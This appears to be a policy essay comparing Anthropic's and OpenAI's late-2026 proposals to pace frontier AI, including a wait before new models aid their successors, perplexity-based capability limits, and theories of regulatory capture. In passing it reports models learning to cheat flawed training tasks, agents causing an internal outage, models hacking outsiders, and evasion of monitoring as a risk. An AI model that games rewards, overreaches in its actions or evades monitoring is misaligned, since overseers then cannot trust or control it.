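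An agreement between rivals to improve their products more slowly might break antitrust law, and Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed him the same day, and counts Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the supporters. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had opposed slowing down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but asked why anyone should let the industry police itself, especially when the company making the proposal was ahead. His objection applies most strongly to the second step, if the companies settle the limits among themselves.

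### Five principles for Congress

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei gave much more of the job to Congress. He outlined a federal law with five elements:

1. Risk assessment: a company assesses the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, put frontier models through mandatory tests.
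3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company must admit them, and they judge whether its safety practices are adequate and work as described.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement: a company waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. Pacing: models may pass certain thresholds of capability only if safety and security have improved to match.

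Some of this extends Anthropic's June framework, which already required risk reports, independent evaluators and, as The Decoder noted, a report to the agency within 15 days of a serious security incident. In June Anthropic had concentrated on deployed models. The larger change is that Amodei now wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, through a defined procedure that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, supports that power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). But he expects officials to face contested judgement calls under any procedure, because the science of risk assessment is not good enough to settle them.

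Amodei's waiting period is meant to avoid having to define which uses of AI in capability research are forbidden. He doesn't object to companies using AI to speed up calculations on their chips or to write code that filters training data, as they have for years. But he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to pursue what he calls "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, with no person involved or able to follow what is happening. It would be hard to write a list of forbidden tasks that drew a line between the two, so a waiting period restricts the newest model instead. If a company finished training a much stronger model on 1 March, a 60-day rule would keep that model out of capability research until 30 April. Researchers could keep using the previous model, and testers would have two months to find problems in the new one before it helped develop its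 successor.

The rule would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might avoid it by making many small improvements. Dean Ball pointed out in 2025 that developers update their models almost weekly. Lifland and his colleagues generously assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Their median estimate was that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. They stress that these numbers are very uncertain, but a short delay makes sense because research would continue on slightly older models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and postponed its next big training run from November to January, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*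 (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei also became more opposed to federal preemption of state law. In June Anthropic would have accepted preemption in exchange for an equally strong federal regime. He now wrote that a federal bill should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*) and that states should be free to go further in most areas. As in June, complying with the federal law would not protect a company from lawsuits.

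### OpenAI's limits relative to people

OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman set out two principles: there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future by building it.

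Amodei's fourth principle limits how fast AI capabilities grow, while OpenAI's first limits how capable AI can become. A company could follow Amodei's principle and still, given enough years, build an AI vastly more intelligent than any person. Under OpenAI's principle, it would have to stop at some point, at least until the limit rose. Altman wrote that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew and as people became more capable, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

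*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how high the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also gave no timetable. The closest it came to a criterion was saying that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the statement, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is close to right if the developers decide when a limit may rise, but too harsh if someone else does, since building codes and drug standards also change over time.

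OpenAI argued that the rules have to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and said that its September pause in training its most capable models had hurt it competitively. In 2018, Microsoft's Brad Smith made the same argument for regulating facial recognition. But Smith went on to describe what a law should contain, while OpenAI's statement is less detailed than its June blueprint.

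Several of the autumn's ideas were older than they looked. The table gives the nearest earlier proposal from a frontier company for each.

| Autumn 2026 | Nearest earlier proposal |
|---|---|
| A limit on the pace of progress | OpenAI's suggestion in May 2023 that developers agree to limit yearly growth in capability; Hassabis's coordinated slowdown in July 2026 |
| A government power to block releases | Altman's licence in 2023; Amodei's June 2026 essay |
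| A government power to block training | Altman's licence for "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" |
| Evaluators permanently inside each company | Only regular outside reviews, as in Anthropic's June framework |
| A wait before a new model helps to build the next | None |
| A ceiling on AI's intelligence relative to people's | None |
| A limit set by how well a model predicts text | None; earlier thresholds used computing power, spending or benchmark scores |

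The waiting period is probably the most important of the new elements. Under earlier proposals that covered internal models, a company would assess those models or report on them. The waiting period would bar a company from using its own model, on its own computers, for the purpose it values most. Altman came closest to this in a 2015 blog post, where he suggested that a person approve each round of changes in self-improving software, but he wrote it before OpenAI existed. Employees also acted before their employers did. Constantin lists a July appeal by 1,134 staff of AI companies among the forerunners of OpenAI's statement.

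### Perplexity as a yardstick

A limit on capability needs a unit of measurement, and on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most seemingly different AI techniques are ways of harnessing one process, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. He therefore thinks tracking this process is the best way to follow progress, and he published OpenAI's scores even though they show competitors where the company stands.

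During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) describes perplexity as the model's "surprise" at what actually comes next. For a text of N tokens, where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability that the model gave to the correct first token, *p*<sub>2</sub> to the correct second token and so on, the formula is:

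perplexity = exp( −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>N</sub>) / N )

Suppose two models read the same four tokens and give these probabilities to the correct ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second token | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Third token | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fourth token | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All four multiplied | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Perplexity | 3.16 | 1.78 |
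| Log-perplexity, or loss | 1.15 | 0.58 |

Model A has a perplexity of about three, equivalent to choosing at random among three equally likely tokens. Model B predicts better, so its perplexity is lower. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). That corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. If companies agreed on a minimum loss of 0.6, they could train Model A but not Model B.

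Under Pachocki's idea, developers would commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would not go out of date as algorithms improve, because a given perplexity on a given text always means the same quality of prediction.

It doesn't always mean the same accuracy, though, because perplexity also depends on the model's confidence. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 on each of ten yes-or-no questions gets all ten right and has a perplexity of 1.82. A second model that gives the right answer 0.99 on nine questions and 0.1 on the tenth gets one wrong, but has a lower perplexity of 1.27.

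Scores are also hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they depend on the data and on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If one company's tokenizer cuts a file into 100 tokens and another's cuts it into 80, and their models predict the whole file equally well, the second model's loss per token will be 25% higher. This problem looks solvable, since Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could quite easily build a shared set of test data.

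### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, welcomed Pachocki's data, published Anthropic's loss curve, and explained why he thought a limit based on loss alone would fail.

His main objection was that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks such as writing code and receive rewards for good results. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, against 149 for o3. A loss limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

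OpenAI's history supports him. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from training after pretraining. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would hardly have slowed the company before late 2025. Pretraining has since started improving quickly again, so a limit would slow companies more now. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of closed models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure the result applies to closed models, particularly once companies can improve only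 the later training.

Kaplan expected a cap to push companies in that direction, which he considers riskier. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so if a practice task has a flaw that lets a model score well by cheating, the training teaches it to cheat. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

He also thought that companies could evade the limit with almost no downside, by changing their training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would catch that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to find, and companies might have legitimate reasons for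 some changes to training.

Pachocki had already conceded that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining, and he had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". The two scientists therefore disagree less about the facts than about how heavily limits should rely on loss. Kaplan would add measures of a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more closely related to the danger, but they are harder to define precisely than the probability of the next token. Lorica (2026) likewise argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that AI's share of the research and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as performance.

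Larsen and colleagues still consider a perplexity cap better than nothing, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, but Pachocki did not name one. They worry more about what they call overhang, in which researchers keep discovering better training methods during a freeze without using them. Once the limit rose, or one company broke it, capability could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. Someone might also steal the methods in the meantime. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on training methods too.

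### Slowing down without China

Neither company wants a full pause. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, the benefits are so large, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not. OpenAI considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing scientific discovery, medical treatments and cyber defence.

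Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and slowing down a little when the driver should stop. After the September essay, Häggström put the lower speed at 50 km/h, but he raised it to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. The comparison works only if the edge is close and the driver can't learn to see better while moving. Amodei disputes the second point because he expects to learn how to make AI safe by studying ever more capable models.

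Lifland thinks that learning will take too long. He argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would need many years of slowdown, and the US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a US slowdown alone cannot be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

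Even Amodei's more modest hope of an extra year or two raises the problem, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 almost matched the best American models in July. He proposes to protect the American lead by tightening chip controls, which might slow Chinese developers enough to allow a pause of that length in the United States. But tighter controls might also make Beijing less willing to negotiate, and his September plan depends on both the controls and the negotiations.

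Governments have agreed on little that would limit the pace of AI development. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. Altman wrote, in a comment on Pachocki's post quoted by Mowshowitz, that AI companies have also agreed to establish safety standards and best practices under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei noted that the accord advocates steps similar to his embedded evaluators across the industry. The companies had still not agreed on common limits in November, when Altman expressed hope that they would.

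## Three explanations for the changes

Between 2023 and 2026 the companies' proposals became lighter and then stricter again. There are three main explanations: the evidence about AI changed, the companies ask for what serves their interests, or they ask for whatever is politically feasible at the time. More than one can be true, and the mix may differ between companies.

### The evidence changed

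Amodei made the fullest case for this explanation in his June 2026 essay. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could already see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it was much less clear what form these dangers would take, how to test for them or what would reduce them. He argues that a detailed law written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks.

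Amodei thinks that if a company fixes its safety requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. He says Anthropic has run into this problem several times with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 95% seems more like a figure of speech than a measurement. Anthropic can rewrite its policy much more easily than a legislature could rewrite a statute.

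On this view, transparency was the right policy until the dangers became clearer. Amodei thinks that happened in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how frontier AI could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks. By the same reasoning, he thinks governments may need harsher measures than he proposed in June if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he didn't want to write them yet.

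Amodei is drawing on the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge. Genus and Stirling quote his 1980 statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). Early on, a society could control a technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains that this is partly because groups with an interest in the technology's survival have grown up around it and obstruct control.

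Collingridge suggested several ways to cope, including keeping options open, making decisions that are easy to correct, and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. A transparency law does well on the first two but does little about entrenchment, and AI companies are among the groups that become entrenched. While legislators wait for better evidence, the companies get richer and more customers depend on them.

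An alternative to waiting was to adopt "if-then commitments", which Carnegie Endowment (2024) described as rules requiring a developer to have specified safeguards in place if its model has a specified dangerous ability. People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frameworks along these lines, and regulators could in principle have enforced them. Such a law still needs a reliable test for the dangerous ability, which nobody had in 2023. But Congress could have set the condition and left an agency to develop the test, so immature science is a better argument against detailed rules than against any binding rule.

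### Interests drive the proposals

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He acknowledged that some rules hurt the industries they cover, but considered them exceptions.

Stigler listed four things an industry may want from the state: money, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. He thought control over entry was usually worth more than money, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share it. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Under his theory, one would expect the leading AI companies to propose rules such as a licence to train frontier models.

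Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, where railway hauls were long (so trucks took less business from the railways), and where more of the roads had good surfaces. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors explained about half the variation in limits between states. The first two factors reflect private interests, but the third partly reflects the public's interest in preventing damage to its roads.

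Stigler qualified his theory by noting that small firms tend to get more from politics than their market share would suggest. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest got 3.8%. Most of the AI companies' proposals exempt small developers. Stigler's theory would predict some such concession, so the exemptions don't rule out an attempt to keep small developers out of the market.

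#### Rules that burden rivals

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) worked out when a large firm gains from a rule it must also obey. A firm that cuts prices to drive out competitors loses money first and may never recover it, but raising competitors' costs can be profitable immediately, even if they all survive. For example, a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

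The strategy pays if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge by more than it raises that firm's average cost. Suppose a testing law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. If some small developers leave the market and prices rise by more than 0.2%, the large company's profit rises even if it sells no more than before.

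The result holds only if customers can't easily switch to a product the law doesn't cover, such as a free open-weight model. If they can, the large company can't raise its prices and has only added to its costs. A company pursuing this strategy would therefore want the law to cover foreign and open-weight models too. A company worried about safety would want the same, so support for wider coverage doesn't show which motive a company has.

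A rule's effect on competition doesn't show why someone wanted it. Sam Peltzman, who revised Stigler's theory, pointed out that rules with real public benefits can also favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). The trials that US law requires are much easier for large drug companies to afford than for small ones, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the business. According to Ball, technology companies have also been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades, though they have often turned existing rules to their advantage.

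#### Promises that forestall a law

A company may instead want no law at all, and voluntary restraint can help it avoid one. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that because campaigning for a law is expensive, an industry can restrain itself just enough that the remaining benefit of a law isn't worth the campaign.

As an invented example, suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 30. If companies voluntarily provide 75, a law would add only 25, less than the campaign would cost, so nobody campaigns. The industry avoids a quarter of what the law would have required, and the public is slightly better off, with 75 instead of the 70 it would have had after a campaign. So a company that regulates itself to avoid a law isn't necessarily cheating anyone, provided it keeps its promise after the pressure for a law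 fades.

Maxwell and colleagues found some support for the theory in data on toxic chemicals. Firms cut their releases when the threat of regulation rose, which the economists measured by membership of conservation groups. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The White House commitments of July 2023, which seven leading AI companies signed together, had much the same form.

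#### What the experts feared

People often call both kinds of conduct "regulatory capture". But a company that wants to burden its rivals should support a strict bill that it can afford to obey, while one that wants to avoid rules should oppose it. A critic who makes both accusations without saying which applies can treat any position the company takes as proof of capture.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, a good law that industry lobbied for isn't capture, and neither is a bad law that industry had nothing to do with.

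The researchers conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States. At the time, none of the experts worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer asked what AI regulation should achieve and what the industry wanted, then showed each expert a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most then.

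Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, and two of those doubted it. One said that AI developers' products hadn't yet succeeded commercially, so the developers weren't trying to protect a market. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The commercial argument no longer holds, but the one about training costs still partly applies at the frontier.

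Agenda-setting came up as a method in 15 interviews and direct advocacy in 13. Agenda-setting means steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider, and some experts gave Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments as examples. Another expert suggested that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid further spending while competitors have to catch up. This motive falls between the two charges.

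Most of the experts did not think capture had already happened in the United States, and Wei and colleagues warn against claiming that it had. Their sample was small and not random, and it reflects what informed outsiders believed before any US law on frontier models existed. The experts also named 14 different goals for AI regulation, which makes it hard to agree on when a policy goes against the public interest.

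*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because it changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and policymakers who know they lack expertise get it from those firms. But Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a rule that matches what one group wanted does not by itself prove capture.

### Companies ask for what politics allows

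Amodei's essay gives a second account of the same years. He writes that it was hard to convince most policymakers of anything beyond a hands-off approach, so Anthropic and other safety advocates pushed for transparency laws, chip export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs. He says these measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". By June 2026 he found policymakers "unusually open", partly because of a public backlash against unregulated AI.

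An advocate can reasonably ask for less than they want when a stricter law is unlikely to pass. Suppose a strict law would do 100 units of good but has a 5% chance of passing, while a modest one would do 30 and has a 50% chance. An advocate who can push only one of them should choose the modest law, because its expected value is 15 and the strict law's is 5. If the strict law's chances rise to 20%, its expected value rises to 20 and the advocate should switch. To outsiders this would look like a change of mind, even though the advocate has learned nothing new about AI and has the same values as before.

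The calculation leaves out bargaining. Legislators often settle between what advocates ask for and what opponents will accept, so an advocate who starts with the modest version may end up with even less. A company that only ever asks for what can pass also gives legislators no reason to think the stronger version is needed.

Amodei's two explanations, unclear risks and a lack of political will, can both be true, since he says good rules would have been hard to design even if the will had existed. But if Congress had been eager to act in 2024, a strict law would have been a mistake if the risks were too unclear, while failing to pass one would have been a missed opportunity if politics was the only obstacle.

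The usual reply to the political explanation is that companies help create the politics they cite. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies telling policymakers not to regulate general-purpose AI so that the United States could win an arms race with China. Two others described companies presenting safety and innovation as opposites. Altman's 2024 op-ed about authoritarian AI and Google's 2025 complaint about too much attention to risks were part of the political climate in which OpenAI and Google then asked for light rules.

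Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), tried to count such influence by applying a list of 27 mechanisms to 100 news articles, and found 249 instances. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a different approach. The count shows how familiar these arguments are, but it does not measure how much capture occurs. The categories also include disputed readings of copyright, privacy and labour law, which are weak evidence of what companies say about AI bills.

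The reply is much stronger against some companies than others. A company that argued for stricter rules and lost can blame the political climate for its modest requests, but a company that spent 2025 arguing against strict rules can't. Companies can also shift public opinion towards regulation. Amodei considers it his duty to be open about AI's risks, and he sees the resulting public concern as democratic accountability.

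### Cheap talk and costly support

If companies' requests change with the political climate, legislators need some way to tell which companies would welcome a stricter law. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when an insincere speaker can make it as easily as a sincere one.

Suppose a testing law would be worth 10 to a willing company, perhaps because it fears an accident at a careless rival, and −30 to a reluctant one. Legislators can't tell which kind a company is. Either kind earns 3 in goodwill by supporting the law in public. Its support also raises the law's chance of passing, so its total payoff from supporting the law is 3 plus that increase multiplied by the law's value to the company.

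| What the company does | Willing company | Reluctant company |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the idea when there is no bill | 3 | 3 |
| Supports a bill and raises its chances by 5 percentage points | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Supports a bill and raises its chances by 20 percentage points | 5 | −3 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 |

When there is no bill, both companies voice support, so legislators can't tell which one is willing to be regulated. If a company's support would raise a bill's chance of passing by 20 points, the reluctant company stays silent and support identifies the willing one. The reluctant company's choice changes at 10 points, where the expected cost of the law equals the goodwill gained by supporting it. Even when there is a real bill, support is uninformative if the bill is certain to fail or certain to pass, because a reluctant company can then gain goodwill without affecting the outcome.

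CSET gives licensing and registration requirements as examples of sunk costs, one of its types of costly signal. But companies bear those costs only when the requirement exists, and they give up very little by asking for one at a hearing.

Support for a pending bill is good evidence against the charge that a company wants no rules. But it doesn't show whether the company is concerned about safety or wants to burden competitors, even when giving that support hurts the company. The willing company would send the same signal if the law were worth 10 to it because of the damage to its rivals.

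### What each explanation predicts

The table splits the explanation from interests in two, because the two charges predict different things.

| | The evidence changed | Companies want to burden rivals | Companies want to avoid rules | Companies follow the politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Requests become stricter soon after new evidence of danger, whoever is in power | Requests become stricter once the company can comply more cheaply than its rivals | Offers appear when a law threatens and weaken when the threat passes | Requests change after elections and shifts in public opinion, even without new evidence |
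| Conduct on bills | The company supports bills that resemble its proposals, in any legislature | It supports strict bills that cost its rivals more | It opposes or weakens bills, or asks for a lighter law to displace them | It supports the strongest bill that seems likely to pass |
| Internal policy | The company adopts safeguards as evidence appears, before any law requires them | It adopts a practice first, then asks for a law requiring everyone to follow it | It adopts modest, visible safeguards and relaxes them when the threat of a law recedes | Its own safeguards may stay stricter than what it asks of government |
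| Who bears the cost | The company accepts costs in proportion to the risk its models pose | Rivals bear more than the company does | The industry bears little, and the public keeps most of the risk | Groups with little political strength bear more, and small firms often get exemptions |

Many of these predictions are the same. In the summer of 2026 there was new evidence of danger, the public wanted regulation, and the leading companies already ran many of the tests they proposed to make compulsory. Every explanation except a wish to avoid rules predicts that companies would ask for stricter regulation, and even a company with that wish might propose a mild federal law to prevent a stricter one. A transparency law that copies the leaders' existing practice also fits more than one explanation, because it gives legislators evidence, requires little change from the leaders, makes other companies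 catch up and has a fair chance of passing.

The explanations predict different behavior in some circumstances. If evidence of danger grows while the government is hostile to regulation, a company following the evidence should ask for more regulation, while one following the politics should ask for less. A company that supports a rule costing it more than its competitors is probably not trying to burden them. If a company fights a bill that closely resembles its own proposal and cannot point to a serious fault in it, its opposition is hard to explain except as a wish to avoid rules. A voluntary safeguard is most informative after the threat of a law has gone, because a company that adopted it only to prevent legislation no longer has a reason to keep it.

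## Whether the changes follow the technology or the politics

A company that follows the evidence is likely to ask for stricter rules soon after new signs of danger, whoever is in power, while one that follows the politics is likely to change its requests after elections and swings in public opinion. The table lists the main changes of stance alongside the technical and political events that happened around the same time.

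| Period | Technical events | Political events | What companies asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to July 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT and GPT-4 | The Senate holds hearings on AI | OpenAI: licences. Anthropic: mandatory tests |
| July to October 2024 | AI coding scores rise steeply | US election campaign | OpenAI leaves licensing out of its plan. Anthropic: a transparency law |
| January to March 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets better at parts of biological weapons work | Trump rescinds Biden's AI order | OpenAI and Google: preemption. Anthropic: "encourage" disclosure |
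| April to July 2025 | Models begin to complete expert-level tasks in British cyber tests | The House votes to suspend state AI rules for ten years | Altman calls heavy-handed prior approval disastrous. Anthropic: a federal transparency law |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | British testers estimate that AI's cyber abilities double every eight months | Public concern grows; Trump signs an order against state AI laws | Amodei: begin with transparency |
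| April and May 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview (7 April) | The White House postpones an order on model review | OpenAI: audits for a few of the most capable models |
| 1 to 10 June 2026 | Anthropic reports on recursive self-improvement (4 June) | Trump signs the order (2 June) | OpenAI: a mandatory test without a block (2 June). Amodei: a power to block (10 June) |
| 12 June to 14 July 2026 | OpenAI's agents cause an internal outage (4 July) | The government restricts two Anthropic models (12 to 30 June) | Altman: an international forum (1 July). Hassabis: an industry-funded standards body (14 July) |
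| 16 July to August 2026 | Companies disclose that their models hacked outsiders | Members of Congress propose a "kill switch" law | Meta returns to open weights (10 August) |
| September to November 2026 | AI speeds up AI research | Senate talks on a safety bill run into disagreement | Amodei: pacing (12 September). OpenAI: limits on capability (30 November) |

A table like this makes it too easy to find causes. Important developments occurred in both the technology and the politics nearly every month of 2026, so any change of stance that year came shortly after one of each. Periods when the technology and the politics pushed companies in opposite directions are more useful for telling the two causes apart, and the clearest is early 2025.

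### Early 2025: more capable models, fewer rules

By his fourth day back in office, President Trump had rescinded Biden's AI order and signed one called "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the change ended a scheme in which the Commerce Department collected the results of red-teaming, where testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

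Two months later, The New York Times' *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* reported that technology leaders had spent just over two years asking Washington to regulate them but had "changed their tune" since the election. Besides the requests in their filings to the White House, companies were lobbying for tax breaks and grants.

The evidence of danger had not weakened. Anthropic was warning the White House about biological weapons, and AI's cyber abilities were increasing. If OpenAI had been following the evidence about its models, it should have asked for more regulation than it did in 2023. It asked for less, which fits either following the politics or wanting to avoid rules.

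The *Times* account fits OpenAI much better than it fits Google or Meta, though. In 2023 Google had preferred existing regulators to a new agency, and Meta had argued for open release, so neither had a licensing proposal to abandon. Even OpenAI's change began before the election. Altman had already left licensing out of his July 2024 op-ed, so the election result can't explain the omission, although he may have been anticipating a change of government.

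OpenAI could reply that it was following different evidence. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, showed that a Chinese company could get close to the American frontier. *Trump's call for AI deregulation gets strong backing from Big Tech* (Pigman and Urbain, 2025) describes companies arguing that looser rules were the only way to keep the US lead. But Altman had made much the same argument six months before R1 came out, so R1 may have strengthened his view but could not have produced it.

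Anthropic's record is mixed. Its softer request on disclosure in March 2025 looks like a political concession, but by June Amodei was asking Congress for a transparency law, even though the same president was in office and the political climate in Washington had hardly improved.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company did not plan to release generally. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to a group of large companies and over 40 other organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar.

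Anthropic sells Claude Mythos Preview, so outside tests matter here. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any of these exercises before April 2025. The model was also tested on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it.

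However, the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. Amodei's claim in June that the model "proves beyond doubt" that AI is of strategic consequence is stronger than these tests support. But the tests do show a large advance, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks, also found a major advance in turning known flaws into working attacks.

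Mythos Preview changed the politics as well. According to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, the White House prepared an order on frontier models in May and invited AI executives to the signing, then abruptly postponed it. Trump signed a nearly identical version on 2 June. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Just Security, thought the administration was trying to stay deregulatory while confronting the cyber risks of models like Mythos Preview.

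The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Part of the industry was therefore still trying to shorten a voluntary review almost two months after the Mythos announcement.

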